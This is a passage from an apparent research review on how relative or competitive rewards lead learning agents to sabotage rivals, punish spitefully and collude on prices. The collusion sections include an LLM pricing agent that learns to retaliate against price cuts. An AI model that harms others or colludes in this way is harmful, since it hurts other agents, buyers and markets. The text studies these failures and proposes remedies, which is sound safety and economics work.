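| L below 1 | Both work | Both work |
| L between 1 and 2 | Depends on where they start | Both work |
| L above 2 | Depends on where they start | Both sabotage |

Noise therefore helps when the penalty is moderate but does harm when it is large. A penalty proportional to the gap is less sensitive, because a tiny gap causes only a tiny deduction. If the noise in the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent gains from sabotaging a working rival only when α exceeds about 25. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is about 5.

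The size of the penalty alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents learn to harm each other. A designer who tests a penalty on agents that already cooperate may find no problem, even though agents trained from scratch with the same penalty learn to sabotage each other.

### When envy protects a shared resource

In the sabotage game, a penalty for being behind can only do harm, but Hughes and colleagues found a game in which it helps. They trained groups of five agents in two simulated worlds, where an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it ate.

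In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. The probability that an apple regrows in a spot is 5% per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. As a result, agents that eat as fast as possible strip areas permanently. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent removes waste from a separate body of water. Cleaning earns no reward, and each episode begins with too much waste for any apples to grow.

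In both games, agents could fire a beam that fined its target 50. A hit cost the shooter 1, and a miss cost nothing.

The researchers couldn't apply the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the rewards at each step, because agents eat at different times. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 11, each appears to be ahead for a moment, although they have earned the same. The researchers instead compared running totals that fade over time:

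smoothed reward now = γλ × smoothed reward at the previous step + reward now

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly past rewards lose weight. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when eaten, 0.9 one step later and 0.35 after ten steps. Each agent could see everyone's smoothed reward.

Agents trained on their raw rewards failed to cooperate in either game. The two penalties helped in different situations, and the results were strongest at α = 5 and β = 0.05.

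| Penalty | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| For being behind | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five | No improvement |
| For being ahead | Small improvement when all five had it | Large improvement, but only if most agents had it |

In Harvest, the penalty for being behind led agents to punish others that ate too fast. Eating too fast raises an agent's smoothed reward above the others', and an envious agent can shrink the gap by fining it. With only two agents, α = 5 and β = 0, a fine takes 1 from the shooter's reward and removes a penalty of five times the gap, so the shooter gains immediately if the gap exceeds 0.2. An agent that learns from its raw reward gets no such immediate benefit. The fines outweigh the gains from overeating, so other agents learn to eat more slowly.

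Fines didn't help in Cleanup because they can discourage an agent from overeating but don't make cleaning more attractive. The penalty for being ahead does make cleaning more attractive, since cleaning makes more apples grow for the others and so narrows the gap. In groups where all five agents had this penalty, two regularly cleaned.

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the penalties mattered. The harm from overeating comes long after the apples are eaten, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting an action with such a distant result. Envious agents are penalised for being behind while the overeating is happening, so they fine the overeaters then too. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. This fits their explanation, but a delay also makes it harder for an envious agent to learn that firing reduces its own penalty. The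 test therefore doesn't separate the effect on the envious agents from the effect on the agents they fine.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that punishment between peers destroys value twice, because the punisher and the target both lose reward and nobody receives it. Each punishing hit in Harvest destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide. The group still earned more in total than agents without the penalty, but Hughes and colleagues report that it lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

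In another of their experiments, envy did only harm. Two players sat in separate rooms, and one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button to remove all the richer player's remaining apples, but would gain none of them. Agents trained on their raw rewards did not press the button, while agents with the penalty for being behind did.

The difference is in how the richer agent got ahead and whether it can respond. In the button game, it was given more apples, so destroying them taught it nothing useful. In Harvest, agents get ahead largely by overeating, which they can stop doing. Even then, nothing guarantees that the fines will fall on the agents that overeat. Willis and colleagues note that selfish agents may punish cooperators to keep them from succeeding.

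### When policing turns into fighting

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained the same kind of agent in a version of Harvest with seven agents and the same fines. Over eight training runs, groups with raw rewards earned an average total of 211 per episode, while groups using the Fehr–Schmidt formula averaged −1,935. Only the beam could push the total below zero, and each hit lowered it by 51, so the agents must have hit each other at least 38 times per episode on average.

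The average of −1,935 has a 95% confidence interval of ±4,576, so a few very bad runs may account for most of it. The study also used a different learning algorithm from the original, and its agents could see the whole map instead of a small area around them.

A fined agent falls about 50 behind in reward, so if it is envious too, it has a strong reason to fine the other agent in return. Hughes and colleagues had suggested that policing agents would avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation, but this only works if the agents learn restraint before a feud begins. With nine agents, the average total reward was −12,818. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more dangerous because each agent has more rivals to fall behind, although they didn't isolate this cause.

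In this version of Cleanup, groups of five agents using the formula earned 964, compared with 248 for groups with raw rewards. In the three-agent version, the setting that performed best in preliminary tests had no penalty for being behind and a penalty weight of only 0.03 for being ahead. This agrees with the earlier finding that guilt, not envy, helps in this game.

A stronger penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating altogether. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by having each agent estimate what the others had earned and could expect to earn from their current positions. The group's total return rose to 1,353, and the poorest agent's rose from 96 to 252.

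### When agents can't earn the same

Mutual work in the sabotage game is stable at any α only because both agents earn the same reward. Suppose the second agent's rewards were all doubled. If both agents worked, they would earn 3 and 6, and the first agent's shaped reward would be 3 − 3α. If the first agent sabotaged instead, both would earn 2 and it would receive no penalty, so it would do better by sabotaging when α exceeds 1/3.

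Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, observed problems of this kind in a ten-agent version of Harvest. Half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other half 1.5. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps but imposed no fine. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the low earners received such large penalties that they stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high earners.

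Demir and colleagues then tried a different rule that penalised departures from equality. Both groups now fired equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game. They conclude that low earners were deliberately aiming at high earners to narrow the gap, even though a high earner may have done nothing wrong.

Their solution is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own standards:

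(current smoothed reward − its lowest so far) / (its highest so far − its lowest so far)

In the unequal sabotage game, the first agent's possible rewards run from 0 to 3 and the second's from 0 to 6. If the formula uses these full ranges, each agent scores 1 when both work, and neither receives a penalty. Sabotage would put the first agent ahead, at 0.67 against 0.33, but the agent would gain nothing from being ahead, so mutual work is stable again.

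With this change, and with agents learning about distant agents only through nearby ones, both groups in Harvest harvested more sustainably, and high earners no longer spent more time out of the game. But an agent that others have always held back has a low personal best, so it can appear to be doing well when it isn't.

### Social value orientation

The equality rule in that experiment is one case of social value orientation, an idea from psychology that describes how a person wants rewards to be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

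angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

| Own reward | Others' average | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 14° |
| 3 | 3 | 45° |
| 1 | 4 | 76° |

Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty proportional to its distance from that angle. At a target of 45°, the penalty is the same whether the agent earns 1 and the others earn 4, or the agent earns 4 and the others earn 1. An agent that is behind can therefore reduce its penalty by harming the others, as the low earners in Harvest did. At a target of 90°, all the reward should go to the others.

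McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played five at a time in Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward per group.

| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
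| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Aiming for equality helped a little in the Harvest variant but produced almost nothing in Cleanup. Populations of pure altruists earned much more, but a few agents collected most of the reward because everyone else was trying to give it away. Mixed populations with a high average target shared their earnings more evenly.

These experiments covered only targets from 0° to 90°, a range in which agents give different weight to others' rewards but do not compete. McKee and colleagues chose it because it was closest to earlier work on reward sharing. The results therefore don't show what happens when some agents are trained to outscore others.

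A later study added one mildly competitive agent. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler formula for an agent with orientation θ:

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

Dividing by cos θ turns this into subtraction with κ = −tan θ. An orientation of −45° therefore gives the full-difference reward (κ = 1), and the −15° that Madhushani and colleagues tested gives κ = 0.27.

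In one of the games, five agents ate mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gave a reward of 1 to the agent that ate it. An orange one reduced the eater's reward by 0.1, froze it for 15 steps and destroyed each red mushroom on the map with a probability of 25%. Each red mushroom that the other four agents lose lowers their average reward by 0.25, which is worth 0.067 to an agent at −15°. Ignoring the time spent frozen, eating an orange mushroom would benefit this agent if the others would otherwise eat more than about six of the red ones on the map.

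Madhushani and colleagues report that agents with low or negative orientations ate red mushrooms and even orange ones, which the researchers call spiteful. An agent at 0° gains nothing from the others' losses, so if such agents also ate orange mushrooms, some of this behaviour must have had another cause, such as random exploration.

### Learning when to punish

In Harvest, envy gave agents a reason to sacrifice reward to punish others. Without envy, they face the second-order free-rider problem. Every agent benefits if one of them punishes overeaters, but each would rather leave the punishing to another.

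In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) compared agents that could punish their own partners with agents that could punish strangers for how they treated others. Punishing strangers led to more cooperation but a much lower total reward for the population than punishing partners did. Dasgupta and Musolesi also warn that agents competing to be chosen as partners may punish cooperators to damage their standing.

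*Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents wrote by deliberating with rules produced by an evolutionary search. In one of the games, an agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. The agents did not propose punishing each other at their own expense in any of the 30 deliberations. When they proposed penalties, the simulation or an overseer would impose them. The evolutionary search did produce rules for costly punishment between peers.

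Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, base punishment on harm instead of envy. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It then fines the other agent for taking those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. If earlier fines haven't reduced the behaviour, it fines less often. An agent with a higher reward is fined only if it does something harmful.

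Tang and colleagues calculated how large fines must be to make contributing worthwhile in a simple game. Five agents can each contribute 1 to a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the four others each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, which means δ must exceed 0.1. In training, agents needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully at δ = 0.3 or more for every fining cost tested, but at δ = 0.2 only if imposing a fine cost no more than 0.4.

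The researchers then removed parts of the method in four more complex games. The table gives the group's total reward.

| Game | Full method | Without the harm-predicting network | Without adjusting how often to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

Identifying harmful actions accounted for nearly all of the difference. Adjusting the frequency of fines appears to have had no effect, but these totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, both of which the adjustment should reduce.

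The method also doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because a formula determines when agents are fined and they can't refuse. Under a competing method that gave agents extra reward for punishing, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

A designer can build the penalty into the reward so that no agent has to give up reward to punish another. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) deducts a fixed amount from an uncooperative agent for each cooperating neighbour it has. If the amount is 0.5, an uncooperative agent with four cooperating neighbours loses 2. The paper bases this on the Fehr–Schmidt model, but an agent surrounded by cooperators is usually ahead of them, so the deduction works more like the model's penalty for being ahead.

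### Rewards that imitate guilt

Researchers usually choose such weights by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one from human behaviour. They used data on 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves and a partner. The participants reported how happy they felt, and Mehta and Shah used these reports to estimate how much worse people feel about a partner's bad result when they are responsible for it. This gave a guilt weight of 1.118.

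They then trained two agents on a similar task. If the deciding agent gambled and its partner received less than the gamble's average payment, the deciding agent lost the guilt weight times the shortfall. For example, if a gamble paid 20 or 0 with equal probability and the partner got 0, the shortfall was 10 and the penalty was 11.18, before the researchers rescaled all the rewards.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Difference between the agents' returns | Total return |
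|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.2 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 1.6 | 18.4 |

The human participants chose safely 48% of the time, so the agents trained with the measured weight came closest to matching them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard error of the measured weight was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the data are therefore compatible with no guilt. The researchers also trained the agents only once at each weight, so chance could explain the difference between 40% and 46%.

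The guilt penalty made the agents more equal but lowered their total return by 19%. The paper doesn't specify whether that return includes the penalty, which averaged 2.9 at the highest weight. If it does, the penalty accounts for much of the decline.

This kind of guilt also differs from the Fehr–Schmidt penalty for being ahead because it depends on how the partner's payment compares with the gamble's average payment, not with the other agent's payment. An agent that gambles and loses along with its partner is still penalised, and it can't reduce the penalty by lowering its own reward to match its partner's.

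## Does picking the best performer have the same effect?

Designers often train many agents at once, keep the ones that earn the most, and replace the rest with copies of them. An agent can rank near the top either by earning more or by making the others earn less. Selection can therefore spread behaviour that harms other agents, even when each agent's score is its raw reward, with nothing subtracted for what the others earn.

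### Small populations

Suppose N agents interact, and those that earn more than the others leave more copies. One agent does something that lowers its own reward by c and one other agent's by h. The average reward of the others falls by h/(N − 1), so the agent's lead over that average grows when

h/(N − 1) > c

The condition for attacking a single rival under subtraction has the same form, with κ = 1.

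In the sabotage game, the saboteur gives up c = 1 and its victim loses h = 2. In a population of two, this puts the saboteur 1 ahead of its victim. In a population of 101, the average of the others falls by only 0.02, so the saboteur ends up 0.98 behind that average. To get ahead, it would have to take more than 100 from its victim for each 1 it gave up. Sabotage becomes more common if agents that happen to sabotage others leave more copies as a result, even if none of them intends anything.

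The idea goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who asked in 1970 whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more. Hamilton's rule is that natural selection favours an act if −C + RB is positive, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is how genetically similar the two are compared with some reference group. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) covers the case where the reference group is the whole population. This group includes the actor, which is identical to itself, so everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than average, and R is −1/(N − 1). Since a harm of h is a benefit of −h, the rule becomes −c + h/(N − 1) > 0, as above.

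Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability, a central concept of evolutionary game theory, to small populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few individuals doing something else can't displace it. In a population of two, this means it never earns less than the strategy it plays against. Schaffer observed that the stable strategies in this case are exactly the equilibrium strategies of the game with full-difference rewards.

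*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) restates the proof and gives an example that matches the sabotage game, except that two workers earn 4 each instead of 3. Working earns more whatever the other agent does, yet the only stable strategy is sabotage, which leaves both with nothing. The paper also proves that a symmetric game with finitely many actions has a stable strategy unless every action loses to some other action, as in rock-paper-scissors.

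Biologists disagree about whether to call such behaviour spite. Patel and colleagues argue that it is selfish, because the actor gains from having weaker competitors. Suppose two birds have ten chicks each, but only two of the twenty can find territories and survive. Each bird can expect one survivor. If one bird loses a chick while killing five of the other's, it has nine of the remaining fourteen chicks and can expect 1.29 survivors, more than before even though it has fewer chicks. By this argument, harm that leaves the actor with fewer descendants can evolve only if the actor directs it at less closely related individuals.

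In later models, harmful behaviour arises in other ways, sometimes in large populations. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024), individuals damage their surroundings at a cost to themselves, which harms whoever lives there later. This behaviour evolved in local populations of 50 even though individuals didn't choose their victims, so it appears to be an exception to the argument above.

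Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Spiteful players offered 10% and demanded 50%, so two of them could never agree. The researchers then made some players prejudiced, meaning they raised their offers and lowered their demands when they met each other. Once this adjustment reached 20 percentage points, two prejudiced spiteful players could agree while still blocking deals with many outsiders. Spite then abruptly became the most common behaviour, more sharply so in larger populations. Unlike the harm in Hamilton's small populations, this harm depends on treating some individuals differently from others.

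Refusing a deal can also do some good. In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) modelled players who bargain over a harvest from a resource that regrows. Each deal depletes the resource, and each refusal lets it recover. When the resource regrew slowly, spiteful refusals dominated while it was depleted, and fair deals became common once it had recovered.

### When only the last opponent matters

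In a large population, harming one individual barely changes the average. But selection may not compare individuals with the average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled a population of unlimited size in which each individual competes only with the opponent it has just met. Two individuals meet at random and each earns a reward. The one that earned less may then switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the gap between their rewards. The share xᵢ of type i changes at the rate

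xᵢ × Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

where aᵢⱼ is what type i earns against type j. This is the replicator equation with full-difference rewards, although no individual's own reward includes a subtraction. If success depends partly on the last encounter and partly on the population average, the term in brackets becomes aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ. Here α is the weight of the last encounter, and it plays the same role as κ.

Morgan and Steiglitz tested this with the Hawk–Dove game, a version of Chicken in which two animals compete for food worth 0.4. Two Doves share it and get 0.2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. Two Hawks fight and lose 0.1 each on average. The table shows where simulated populations of 1,000 settled and the average reward implied by those numbers.

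| Weight of the last encounter (α) | Hawks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

A weight of 0.1 eliminates almost everything the population earned, and a weight of 0.2 eliminates the Doves. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, where success usually depends on more than one encounter.

A result that Karev restates from Hilbe (2011) covers the cases in between. If individuals interact and compete within random groups of size N, selection acts as though each reward aᵢⱼ were

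aᵢⱼ − (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/N = (1 − 1/N)aᵢⱼ − (1/N)aⱼᵢ

Dividing by 1 − 1/N gives the subtraction rule with κ = 1/(N − 1), so groups of 2, 5 and 101 give κ = 1, 0.25 and 0.01. In the sabotage game, where the threshold is 0.5, saboteurs can displace workers only when individuals compete in pairs. In the stag hunt, where the threshold is 0.25, groups of up to four lose the better equilibrium. Only the number of individuals competing directly matters, not the size of the whole population.

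Karev also asked which value of the weight κ would win if populations with different values competed. The winner was κ = 0 in one Prisoner's Dilemma and κ = 1 in another. This seems to depend on whether the reward for mutual defection is positive or negative. In both games everyone eventually defects, so a population grows at a rate of (1 − κ) times that reward, which was 1 in the first game and −2 in the second. Adding 3 to every reward in the second game would reverse the result without changing anyone's incentives, so the model doesn't show that evolution generally favours either value.

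### Training that keeps the top agents

A designer's first check is whether the agents can affect each other's scores. If each agent trains alone in its own copy of the environment, it can reach the top only by earning more reward. Keeping the best performers is then as harmless as comparing separate answers from a language model.

If the agents are scored on games against each other, selection can reward harming rivals. With two agents, keeping the better one has the same effect as a full-difference reward. With more agents, harming one rival does less to improve an agent's position relative to the average, but many selection schemes use a cut-off instead of an average. Suppose the designer keeps the top five of ten agents, and the fifth has earned 9, the sixth 8 and the seventh 5. If the sixth gives up 1 to make the fifth lose 3, they finish with 7 and 6, and the sixth is kept instead of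 the fifth. The sixth's lead over the average of the others has fallen by 1 − 3/9 = 0.67, so a reward relative to that average would have penalized the sabotage.

An agent far above the cut-off would gain nothing from the same attack. Rank-based selection therefore rewards harming rivals most when scores are close, or when an agent can identify the rivals just above it.

Learning and selection can also favor opposite behaviors. In the sabotage game, agents that learn from their raw reward become more likely to work. But if the designer pairs them up and copies the winner of each pair, the agent that sabotaged more gets copied. The result depends on how much the agents learn between rounds of selection and how much they differ when the designer selects.

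### Ranked tournaments

Researchers also use tournaments to find good strategies. In the most famous ones, run by Robert Axelrod, strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played each other, and tit-for-tat did well. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld explains why ranking entrants can encourage sabotage.

Suppose players occasionally get a chance to lower their opponent's reward by 100, without affecting their own and without the opponent noticing. A player that only wants a high reward has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank does, because the opponent might otherwise finish above it. Such a player would even give up a little of its own reward to do it.

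Paying entrants in proportion to their reward would remove this incentive, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. The organisers would be paying people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent this might bring the tournament under gambling regulations. Much of the prize is also attention and prestige, which organisers can't hand out in proportion to reward.

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, but the organisers rank it only against members of its own. An entrant therefore can't improve its rank by lowering an opponent's reward.

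Suppose 40 otherwise equal entrants all play each other, and one of them gives up 1 point of reward in each match to reduce its opponent's reward by 100. Its average reward per match falls by 1. Each of the others loses 100 points in one of its 39 matches, which lowers its average by 2.56, so the saboteur wins the tournament. If the entrants are instead split into two groups, and each plays only the other group but is ranked within its own, the saboteur lowers only the other group's rewards. It then finishes last in its own group, 1 point behind everyone else.

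The main drawback is that each entrant faces fewer opponents. With 40 entrants in two equal groups, each meets 20 opponents (Oesterheld says 19) instead of 39. If luck in the draw of opponents is the main source of error, this makes the average scores about 40% less precise. The loss matters less in a large tournament, but so does the original problem, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival.

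Outsiders can also bring the incentive back. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run a tournament in which they all play each other and announce a different winner. Even if the organisers publish only the scores, people may compare them across the two groups. The organisers could instead report how far each entrant finished behind the leader of its group. But if both groups include nearly identical strategies, such as one that always defects, a careful reader could use them to put both groups' scores on the same scale. Publishing only ranks would prevent this but hide how close the runner-up came. It might also encourage riskier strategies, since a close second would earn less credit.

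The remedy also works only if the matches are independent. If the agents in group B remember earlier matches, an agent in group A could provoke them into defecting against everyone they meet next, including its rivals in group A. Resetting the agents before each match would prevent this.

It is unclear how much sabotage ranking causes in practice. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and larger in more complex games. Having many entrants doesn't always discourage sabotage. If only two of them have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum.

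### Firms that want to beat each other

So far, harm among the agents has been bad for everyone in the game. In a market, there are also buyers to consider.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Economists call this Cournot competition. The more the firms produce, the lower the price. Let the margin on each unit, which is the price minus the cost, be 12 minus their total output. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r then earns

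q(12 − q − r)

If the rival produces 4, a firm that produces q earns q(8 − q), which is highest when q is also 4. Two profit-seeking firms therefore produce 4 each, the margin is 4, and each earns 16. If they formed a cartel, they would produce 3 each, the margin would be 6, and each would earn 18.

Now suppose each firm wants to maximise its profit minus its rival's. That difference is

(q − r)(12 − q − r) = (12q − q²) − (12r − r²)

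The firm's output affects only the first bracket, which is highest at q = 6 whatever the rival produces. Both firms therefore produce 6, which reduces the margin and their profits to zero.

The firms expand because if one firm raises its output from 4 to 5, its own profit falls from 16 to 15, but its rival's falls from 16 to 12. If each firm maximizes its own profit minus κ times its rival's, each produces 12/(3 − κ), so any positive κ raises output above 4.

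The table includes the buyers' gain, which is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. In this example, it equals half the square of total output.

| Firms | Output each | Profit each | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 3 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Profit-seeking (κ = 0) | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| κ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| Full difference (κ = 1) | 6 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

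When κ rises from 0 to 1, the two firms lose 32 in total and buyers gain 40. The combined gain to firms and buyers is highest when the firms do worst. Agents can therefore harm each other without causing harm overall, so a designer has to decide whose rewards count. The benefit to buyers may not last, because if the firms had fixed costs, such as rent, they would lose money at this output and might go out of business.

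Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this kind of competition to challenge Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation is a good summary of what it takes for a firm to survive. Schaffer showed that this can fail when firms are large enough to influence the price, because a firm may give up some profit while hurting its profit-maximising rivals more. In the example above, suppose one firm always produces 6 and the other chooses its most profitable response, which is 3. The margin is 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9. If only the more profitable firm survives, the survivor is the one that wasn't maximising its profit given its rival's output.

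Adding competitors doesn't weaken this incentive, because a firm that expands lowers the price for all its rivals. With any number of firms, the one with the largest output earns the most as long as the margin is positive.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can reach this competitive outcome by copying success, even if they don't care about their rivals' profits. Vega-Redondo (1996) proved that if firms in a Cournot market tend to imitate successful behaviour and rarely experiment, in the long run they all produce the competitive quantity, which is 6 each in this example.

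Suppose both firms start by producing 4, and one tries 5. It earns 15 while the other earns 12, so the other copies it. Both now earn 10, less than the 16 they started with, but neither sees the other doing better. The same thing happens when one of them tries 6, which leaves both earning 0. If one firm then goes back to 5, its profit rises from 0 to 5, but its rival earns 6, so it copies the rival and returns to 6.

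Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the proof fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity then occurs some of the time. But when they ran experiments to test this, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well.

People may eventually learn to compete less fiercely. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), groups of two or three people played a Cournot game for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The players didn't know how profits depended on quantities, but they could see what everyone had produced and earned. In a group of two, each player would earn 10 per period at the competitive quantity, 40 at the Nash equilibrium and 69 in a cartel.

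Within 50 periods, output was close to the competitive level, as in earlier and shorter experiments. It then fell, often reaching the Nash level by around period 100, and kept falling until pairs were almost fully colluding. An experiment that ended after 50 periods would have missed this decline. Friedman and colleagues found that players had stopped copying the most profitable rival. Instead, they matched the others' quantities and kept adjusting their own in whichever direction had last raised their profit.

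### Pricing agents that collude

Learning algorithms can collude too, even when each one learns only from its own profit. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines collusion as agents earning more than at the Nash equilibrium while leaving someone else worse off, with the threat of punishment deterring them from deviating. The paper also cites evidence from real markets, including a study of German petrol stations that found higher margins where both stations in a local duopoly had adopted algorithmic pricing.

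A high price alone doesn't prove that agents are punishing each other for undercutting. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) tested for punishment directly. They trained ten pairs of agents to sell large holdings of the same asset. Selling quickly lowers the price for both agents, so they do better if both sell gradually. All ten pairs had lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then forced one agent to start with the first trade of a different plan, which would have been profitable if the other agent hadn't reacted. In every run, the other agent responded by selling faster, and the deviating agent lost more than it had gained.

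In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that agents with the same profits can behave very differently. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices using a form of GRPO. For each test, they ran two copies of a market with the same random numbers and made one agent cut its price by 10% in one of the copies. They measured how much the rival cut its price in response.

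| Trained against | Profit when playing a copy of itself (0 = Nash, 1 = cartel) | Rival's price cut, as a share of the forced cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0% |
| A rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0% |
| A rival that undercuts it | 0.96 | 100% |

These figures come from one training run for each kind of opponent. In self-play, the model learned to set its price a fixed amount above its costs and ignore its rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut. Only the model trained against an undercutting rival learned to match price cuts, and this made a 10% cut unprofitable in just four of nine runs. Simpler Q-learning agents, which tried every possible price during training, punished cuts more harshly, lowering their own prices by 1.3 times the original cut.

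Sivachandran and Paleja reduce collusion by penalising retaliation. Their method measures how differently an agent behaves after its rival cooperates and after its rival deviates. If an agent sets a high price 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the difference is 0.7, and the method deducts 0.7 times a chosen penalty from the agent's reward. It also gives the agents artificial experiences in which deviating goes unpunished. Together, these changes substantially reduced collusion in games where Q-learning agents chose prices or quantities.

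Subtracting the rival's profit should also discourage collusion, just as it discourages cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the two-firm example, the threat of producing the equilibrium quantity forever after a defection can sustain the full cartel if the discount factor γ is at least 0.53 at κ = 0. This minimum rises to 0.61 at κ = 0.5, 0.85 at κ = 0.9 and 1 at κ = 1. The 2026 experiments don't test this prediction because they trained agents on their own profits or trading costs. The prediction also doesn't cover agents like the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, which set prices far above the cartel level without responding to its rival.

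## Can competitive rewards leave an agent wanting others to lose?

In the sabotage game with κ = 0.75, an agent learns to sabotage its rival because doing so raises its shaped reward. If the designer then switches the agent to its raw reward, sabotage only lowers its reward by 1. An agent that harmed its rival only for the reward now has no reason to continue, but one that has come to want its rival to lose will keep giving up that reward. Only the second agent is spiteful, because it values the rival's loss as an end in itself.

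### Telling spite from habit

An agent may keep sabotaging others without being spiteful, though. Once learning stops, its policy is fixed, so it keeps sabotaging even if the reward changes. If learning continues, the habit can still take a long time to fade. Under replicator dynamics with raw rewards, an agent that works 1% of the time needs 4.6 time units to get back to 50%, and one that works 0.01% of the time needs 9.2. The second agent takes longer because it starts out working less often, so its slower recovery isn't evidence of greater spite.

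A better test gives the agent choices it has never practised. For example, it could play a new game once with an unfamiliar player, where only its own raw reward counts.

| Option | Agent gets | Stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Pay 1 to harm the stranger | 2 | 1 |
| Pay 1 for no effect | 2 | 3 |

An agent that wants the highest raw reward does nothing. A confused agent, or one that chooses at random, should pick the harmful and useless options about equally often. If an agent picks the harmful one much more often, the stranger's loss must matter to it. The stranger must have no chance to respond later, or the harm could be a way of deterring future attacks. The tester should also vary who starts ahead, since an envious agent may harm others only when it is behind.

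A tester can describe the payoffs to a language model in the prompt, but the model may misread the numbers or take the description as a hint that it should compete.

### Four routes to spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes how training might make an agent want others to lose. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. The paper counts an agent as spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This broad definition includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

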